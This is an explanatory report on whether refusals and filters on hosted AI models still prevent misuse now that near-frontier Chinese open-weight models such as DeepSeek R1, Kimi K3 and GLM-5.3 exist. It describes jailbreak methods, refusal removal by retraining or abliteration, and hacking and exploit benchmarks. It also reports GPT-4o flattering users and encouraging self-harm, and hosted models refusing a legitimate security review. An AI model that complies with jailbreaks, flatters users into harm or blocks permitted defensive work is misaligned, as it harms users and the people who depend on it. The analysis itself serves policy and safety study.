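# DeepSeek-R1, Chinese open-weight models and the value of misuse safeguards on hosted AI

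## What is the substitution argument, and what would count as a test of it?

The substitution argument is that the safeguards against misuse that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put on their AI models prevent little or no harm, because a person refused by one company's model can take the same request to a freely downloadable model that is about as good. The argument gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) that anyone could download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe R1's performance as comparable on a number of benchmarks to that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen series), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) later released stronger downloadable models.

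### Open weights, hosted models and their safeguards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any input. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although their developers usually keep the training code and data private. A hosted model is one that people reach only through a provider's servers, using a chat window or a programming interface. Providers can host open-weight models too. DeepSeek, for example, publishes R1's weights and has also served the model through its own app. Safety tests of the app and of the downloaded model can therefore give different results.

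Developers protect models at two levels. Refusal training uses example answers and human ratings to adjust the weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. System-level safeguards work outside the model. They include classifiers that screen what users type and what the model returns, monitoring of accounts over time, and bans. These safeguards depend on control of the server, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which sorts safeguards by how much control over the deployment they require, points out that such measures cannot constrain inputs or outputs once a malicious user runs the model directly.

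Downloaded models at least keep their refusal training, but people can get around it in two ways. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Known methods include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, and splitting it into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models. The second way, refusal removal, requires access to the weights. The user retrains the model on examples of compliance, or edits the weights directly (a method known as abliteration), until it no longer refuses. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls this relatively straightforward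 with current models, with minimal loss of function. Few misusers need to do it themselves, since others already share modified models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

A developer who discovers a problem in an open-weight model after release has few options. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have withdrawn in the same way. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone determined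 can find a copy elsewhere.

Monitoring by the developer fails for a similar reason. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the places where a person can run open weights: a local machine, a general cloud service, or a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer doesn't see the requests in any of these places by default. A specialist host knows which model its customers are using, so some monitoring is still possible there.

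### The four premises

People tend to make the substitution argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out for a given harmful task, such as writing malware, it needs four premises:

1. An open-weight model is good enough for the task.
2. The safeguards on that model are weak, or the user can remove them.
3. The misusers whom hosted models block know of the open-weight model and can use it.
4. They do switch to it.

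If all four hold, hosted safeguards prevent no harm. Their only effect is to burden honest users, whose legitimate requests sometimes resemble harmful ones.

The conclusion that hosted safeguards prevent no harm requires the premises to hold for practically every task and every misuser. It fails if even one sizeable group gives up after a refusal. The weaker conclusion, that hosted safeguards prevent less harm than they used to, requires only that some blocked misusers, on some tasks, get part of the help they wanted from an open-weight model. People can easily mistake support for the weaker conclusion for support for the stronger one, because the same evidence (a capable model, a high attack success rate) appears to support both.

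The argument also makes two assumptions. The first is that hosted safeguards block people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use phishing to show why they may not. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model that writes marketing copy will write one without a jailbreak. The safeguard then fails without anyone switching to an open-weight model. The second assumption is that the ability of open-weight models does not depend on how well companies guard the hosted ones. This is open to doubt, since developers can train one model on the outputs of another (distillation).

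### Who makes the argument

David Sacks, an investor and co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, put the substitution argument in a form that others repeated. He wrote in July 2026 that there is "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue", and that doing so only makes the country less competitive. "Without issue" could mean that Chinese models do not refuse, which would make this the substitution argument, or that no harm has followed. The second reading is a claim that the tasks are not dangerous, which would hold even if nobody switched models. Axios (2026), in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, reported a separate post from the same month, about Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. In it, Sacks argued for a hands-off approach to regulation while "addressing risks in a targeted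 way", which leaves room for some limits.

In the letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) quoted Sacks with approval after a hosted model refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems. Yet Ng also accepted that models should refuse some requests, including those for detailed directions to harm oneself or others and for help with clearly criminal acts. This is inconsistent with the full argument, because a criminal can switch models as readily as anyone. Ng's objection is better read as one about which requests companies refuse. On this reading, refusals in security work, where attackers and defenders ask for the same things, hinder defenders more than they hinder attackers.

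Ng's second letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), describes how Ng's team sought a security review of OpenWorker, its own open-source software. The team asked Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither would complete the review, so the team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. This is good evidence that safeguards burden honest users and that skilled ones switch. It also weakens the complaint somewhat. If switching is easy enough to make safeguards useless against misusers, it should also be easy for honest users, and their burden is then small. The burden falls mostly on honest users who cannot switch, for instance because an employer forbids Chinese models, and on the American companies that lose business, which was Sacks's concern.

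More careful writers conclude only that open-weight models reduce the value of safeguards on hosted models. Rescorla considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and calls guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective". At best, Rescorla argues, they will force well-funded attackers to use open-weight models, supply their own computing power and accept results slightly behind the frontier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026) applies similar reasoning to government limits on two Anthropic models. It reports that comparable Chinese models came out in the same week, so the limits could provide "friction and time", which it grants is worth something. Narayanan and Kapoor had reached a related position before R1. They wanted most defences against misuse to sit outside models, in email scanners for example, but conceded that a hosted provider can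 review an account's past queries, and that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people.

### Marginal risk, turned round

All these positions compare the world with a safeguard to the world without it, given what else is available. Kapoor and colleagues worked out the best-known version of that comparison in order to judge open releases. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already pose. Their framework has six steps:

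1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low at the time, partly because attackers already had good tools. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users can adapt open image models to depict a particular person and easily get round any guardrail.

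In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right measure for openness. But most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the baselines this requires, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The substitution argument reverses the comparison, so that the safeguard on a hosted model is being assessed and open-weight models are part of the baseline. A safeguard's marginal value is how much more harm misusers would do without it, given their alternatives. The six steps carry over with little change. One still has to name a specific threat and kind of misuser, and the second step becomes a question about how much harm such people could do with open weights alone. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this use, since they accept baselines other than the status quo, including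 release through a provider's interface, and warn against assuming that closed models are safer without examining how well their defences work.

A developer can justify publishing weights by arguing that people jailbreak hosted models anyway, and a hosted provider can then justify dropping a safeguard because the weights are public. Each judgement may be right when considered alone, even as the two together increase the total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the use of earlier open releases as the baseline for new ones "a slippery slope", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound. Publishing weights is the graver decision because it can't be undone, while a provider can restore a safeguard it has dropped.

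### Why January 2025 serves as a test

For some kinds of misuse, the premises held well before R1. By early 2024, people were already using open image models to make vast numbers of fake sexual pictures, whatever the makers of hosted image generators did. For tasks that need long chains of reasoning, the first premise was doubtful because the strongest reasoning models were hosted, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence in 2024 that malicious users had automated vulnerability discovery with open models. R1 changed that premise abruptly, while the other conditions stayed roughly the same. Even so, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), published five months later, puts the historical gap between open and hosted models at six months or more and says it probably still existed.

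The capability lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If only the newest hosted model can do a task, its safeguards are worth something until an open-weight model catches up. A six-month lag protects nobody when the task needs only the ability of last year's models, because open-weight models already have it.

A simple comparison of misuse before and after January 2025 would still mislead, because hosted models also improved, far more people began to use AI of every kind, and providers published more about the abuse they found. More crime with Chinese models is therefore weak evidence by itself. If the substitution argument is right, misusers should have moved from hosted Western models to open-weight ones, which is different from misuse growing on both. The change should also be largest in work that needs reasoning,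 and small in work such as writing phishing emails, which older open models could already do.

| Premise | What one would see if it held | What one would see if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good enough | Open-weight models complete the harmful task about as often as hosted ones, at a similar total cost | Misusers do the easy steps with open weights and return to hosted models for the hard ones |
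| 2. Weak or removable safeguards | High attack success rates on the original model; stripped copies appear soon after release and lose little ability | Refusals survive retraining, or removing them ruins the ability the misuser wanted |
| 3. Known and usable | Criminal forums recommend particular models and share set-up guides; unskilled offenders run them | Only skilled or well-funded groups run them; novices stay with ordinary chatbots |
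| 4. Actual switching | People whom a provider has banned turn up using open weights; hosted misuse falls where open models have caught up | Blocked people give up, try jailbreaks, open new accounts or go to another hosted service |

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the first row. A Semafor columnist argued in July 2026 that Kimi K3 fit a pattern of Chinese open-weight models that score well on benchmarks, which developers can easily cheat on, and then disappoint. Cost also matters. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a study of the economics of finding software flaws, notes that open weights replace the provider's fees with spending on hardware, engineering and checking. A cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall than an expensive one that produces few, so the fair test is the total cost of reaching a fixed standard of result.

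The first and third premises are also in tension, because a misuser may not be able to run a model that is good enough. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, as The Decoder reported in 2026, does not fit on a single Nvidia DGX B200 AI server even when compressed. Small models run on a laptop but can do less. A misuser without the hardware for a large model can rent access from a hosting company, but the company can then monitor their use and ban them. Evidence about the third premise therefore has to show which model people ran and where.

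The fourth row is the hardest to fill in. Continued misuse of hosted models could mean that the premise is wrong, or only that jailbreaks are easy and nobody has needed to leave. It counts in favour of hosted safeguards only if the people who stayed got less done than they wanted. Providers can describe the misusers they caught on their own servers, but someone who moved to a private machine leaves no trace with any AI company. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is not evidence of safety. For the same reason, a shortage of recorded switching is weak evidence that people stayed. Police investigations, seized computers and malware that contains calls to a named model can supply some of the missing evidence, but only about offenders who got caught.

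## How close to the frontier did the Chinese open-weight models come?

The first premise of the substitution argument is that an open-weight model is good enough for the harmful task. Between January 2025 and December 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The lower estimates come mostly from developers' own benchmarks and general indexes, while the higher ones come from tests that involve unpublished questions, long tasks or hacking.

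### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 75.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 48.9%.

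DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general language model it had published a month earlier. The main step was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program marked them, and training made the better ones more likely. A first version, R1-Zero, had only this training. It learned to reason at length, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore trained the model on a few thousand readable worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

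DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These distilled versions are weaker than R1, but the smallest ones can run on a laptop.

Stronger models followed every few months. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the release month of most of them, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, records whether the licences of several restrict use.

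| Model | Developer | Release | Size and licence, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and distilled versions | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion parameters (distilled: 1.5 to 70 billion); MIT licence |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | Largest open version 235 billion; unrestricted |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 671 billion; unrestricted |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion |
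| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 1 trillion; some restrictions on use |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 1 trillion; unrestricted |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | A little over half the size of Kimi K3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026, weights in November | 2.8 trillion; Moonshot's own licence |

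A criminal will ignore a licence. The terms matter more to the companies that host these models for others.

Some strong Chinese models don't belong in the table because their developers didn't publish the weights. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen3 models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own servers. It did the same with Qwen4-Max, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

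### Measuring a lag in months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on the Progress Index to when its weights became public. The index is a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. R1 was 130 days behind. Counting back from its release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI launched o1-preview, the early version of o1. This is less flattering than DeepSeek's own comparison with the finished o1, which was only six weeks old when R1 appeared.

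This method can understate the gap when the frontier jumps. Suppose the best closed model's score jumps from 80 points to 100. An open-weight model that later scores 81 gets the same date as one that scores 100. The lag also grows by a day every day after an open-weight model's release until a better one comes out, so a figure for "now" will usually be larger than a figure for the release date.

An index also has to combine tests of different difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, does this with item response theory, a method from the marking of exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

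pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit which models solved which tasks.

The formula implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. If two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, so a gap of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

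CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. On CAISI's scale, that 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). (CAISI's page on V4 Pro rounds the scale to a threefold difference for every 200 points, which would give 12.5.) How much this matters depends on the task. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, and few users would notice the difference. If V4 Pro solves it 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

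The method's weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill. In the V4 Pro test, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so most of that score has little to do with any particular kind of misuse. In later assessments, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks.

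### General ability

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about 8 months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied a lag of about 2 months, with V4 Pro close to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both sets of results can be accurate, because they cover different tasks. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, for GLM-5.2 (which it tested two months later) and for GPT-5.5 vary greatly by task:

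| Test | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-run school mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing faults in public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | – | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
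| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 39% | 71% |

One explanation is that public test questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests. The large gaps on the two unpublished tests fit this. But CAISI took the hacking puzzles from a public platform, and the gap there is just as wide, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese models also seem weaker at work that takes many steps.

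CAISI (2025) measured R1 at 72.6% on GPQA, close to DeepSeek's own figure, but at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. CAISI ran the model as an agent, which has to explore the software on its own, while DeepSeek used a fixed procedure that divides the repair into set stages. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers' because of such differences. R1 also solved only 16.7% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so this comparison shows a weakness in R1 but doesn't measure how far it lagged at release.

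Further training quickly improved R1. R1-0528, an update released four months later, scored 35.5% on Cybench and 44.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and 56.2%. Its Cybench score was below the 49.5% of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, though Kimi beat gpt-oss on CAISI's other hacking test. So someone looking for a downloadable model to help with hacking in late 2025 would not necessarily have chosen a Chinese one.

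Developers' claims about later models were also more generous than outside tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and overall about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 465* that the model had strong scores but some brittleness, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the tests. Distillation from closed models is another possible cause of such unevenness.

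CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it belongs to the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary of its first tests in September 2025, includes a statement by the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". But in the V4 Pro test, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. These are good reasons to trust the individual scores, but the 8-month estimate also depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them.

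Other groups found shorter lags. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, but the index has wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, released the same week as Kimi K2.6. An average over several models is more reliable than any one of these scores, but a difference of a month or two between two estimates means little.

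Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different method to estimate the lag at 4.4 months. It measured the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a human would need for them. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed model handles tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open model handles (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla found that the length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, and the gap would close if both trends continued. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's.

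### Hacking: short tasks and whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which AISI tested in two ways.

In the first test, the models tried 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that take an expert ten years to learn. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

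The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even at release.

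AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on. It is also unclear why the models stalled. They may have lacked the skill for one particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters for misuse because a skilled human could help a model past a single hard step, but would have to take over much of the work from a model that can't follow a long plan.

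AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined attacker could work for weeks on instructions and tools for one model. The token limits could also have held back models that need many tokens to reach an answer. AISI checked this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens on a larger set of the short tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

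Runs with the same token limit can differ widely in cost, however. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. These figures leave out tasks where the cheaper model fails, so they understate its total cost. The savings also depend on which closed model is used for comparison. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

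The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test in which the model is given a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and must turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so on 20 on average. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many tasks, and its overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

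On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most capable US models finished it in six and seven.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. Kimi K3 was three months behind if an attacker needs only one success, but it had not caught up if the attack has to work most of the time. On a real network, repeated failures would probably alert someone, but The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

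These results were much worse than Kimi K3's general scores suggest. By Raschka's method, the model was 95 days behind the frontier at release, about level with GPT-5.5. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, judged it the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1.

The gap in writing attacks narrowed within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from August 2026, can build complete working attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. The paper comes from researchers at Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival's free model, but independent work supports the finding. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes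 into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed one click from the victim.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, nevertheless places GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier than AISI had placed GLM-5.2 on short tasks. Different start dates may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Barry's estimate as a comparison with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago", counting from October. The lag would be about two months shorter, and close to AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, if it were counted from GLM-5.3's release in August.

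In nearly all these comparisons, the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which is the right way to compare ability. But someone who tries to misuse a closed model with its safeguards on doesn't get its full ability, so a six-month lag may understate how useful the open-weight model is to that person.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. In outside testing, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier before.

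By Raschka's count, Moonshot's model was 64 days behind the frontier when the company released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Anyone who wants the strongest downloadable model will therefore choose a Chinese one.

Hacking results for GPT-6 Astra came out in the same week as Raschka's figures. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 out of 12, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.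 OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly ahead on one index of a model that can break into a well-secured network without help, but this doesn't show that Kimi can do the same. The index's ten tests, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cover office work, coding, science and long documents, and none involves attacking a network. AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it plans to test other developers' models.

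The result for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how a lag of two or three months can be trivial on a benchmark where scores rise gradually but decisive on a task that suddenly becomes possible. Kimi K3 had beaten that model on 19 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, yet a few months separated a model that always failed on Zero Energy from one by the same company that always succeeded.

Moonshot also measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The reduction was modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. If Moonshot's figures are right, the model gained far more hacking ability in three months than the company removed. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6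 Astra on ExploitBench, but testers have run that benchmark in different ways, so this score may not be comparable with Moonshot's.

### Which tasks "near-frontier" describes

The Chinese models can fairly be called near-frontier on questions with short, checkable answers. In mathematics and science, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were within about six points of GPT-5.5. They were also close on repairs to well-known software and short hacking tasks, where the Chinese models lagged by four or five months by mid-2026. Mozilla found that open-weight and closed models are both good enough for work that takes a human less than eight hours. The remaining gap hardly matters for most of what an ordinary criminal might want from a chatbot, such as a script, a translation or an explanation.

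Since August 2026, Chinese open-weight models have also been near the frontier in some expert work. GLM-5.3 can turn a published security fix into a working browser attack, which only the best closed models could have done in the spring. The open models are a few months behind in this work, and whether that delay is useful depends on how fast defenders fix their systems.

It does not fit long attacks that a model must complete alone, or work on unfamiliar software. On PortBench the two models scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, while the best closed models finished it six or seven times. Only closed models are known to have succeeded against well-secured networks like Zero Energy.

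## What did the early 2025 safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 show?

Within weeks of R1's release, testers published failure rates ranging from 12% to 100%. Most of the spread came from differences between the tests. R1 usually responded safely to harmful requests made directly, but it usually complied when the request used a jailbreak. DeepSeek replaced this version of R1 in May 2025, so the results describe an older model. The second premise of the substitution argument is that open-weight models have weak safeguards, and these tests were early evidence on whether that was true of a downloadable model with reasoning close to the frontier.

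### The Cisco test

The 100% figure comes from Cisco, a networking company whose AI security team worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They published it on 31 January 2025, 11 days after R1 came out. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. A program then looked for a jailbreak for each request. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the requests themselves as common jailbreaks. The team used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

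The team ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one, which makes the results repeatable. This setting minimizes randomness but doesn't make a model any stricter about harmful requests, though Cisco calls it the most conservative setting.

The program found a working jailbreak for all 50 requests to R1. The other five models did better, some of them only slightly:

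| Model | Access | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open weights | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights | 48 | 96% | 86–100% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | Hosted | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | Hosted | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hosted | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Hosted | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

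News reports disagree about how often attacks on Claude succeeded. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26%, the same as o1-preview, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* supports the higher figure, since it puts every model except R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own breakdown also supports it, with attacks on Claude succeeding for 87.5% of the cybercrime requests and about 26% of the requests in other categories. Seven out of eight cybercrime requests and 11 out of the other 42 would give those rates, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%.

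If that reconstruction is right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only one of the eight cybercrime requests. That sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the overall gap between Claude and R1 clearly doesn't apply to every kind of misuse.

### What 50 successes out of 50 can support

If the program could break R1 on a share *p* of all HarmBench requests, its chance of succeeding on 50 random ones in a row would be *p*⁵⁰. This falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval, when *p* is about 0.93. So the test is good evidence that this attack would have worked on at least 93% of HarmBench. It isn't evidence that R1 would answer every harmful request, or that every attack would work.

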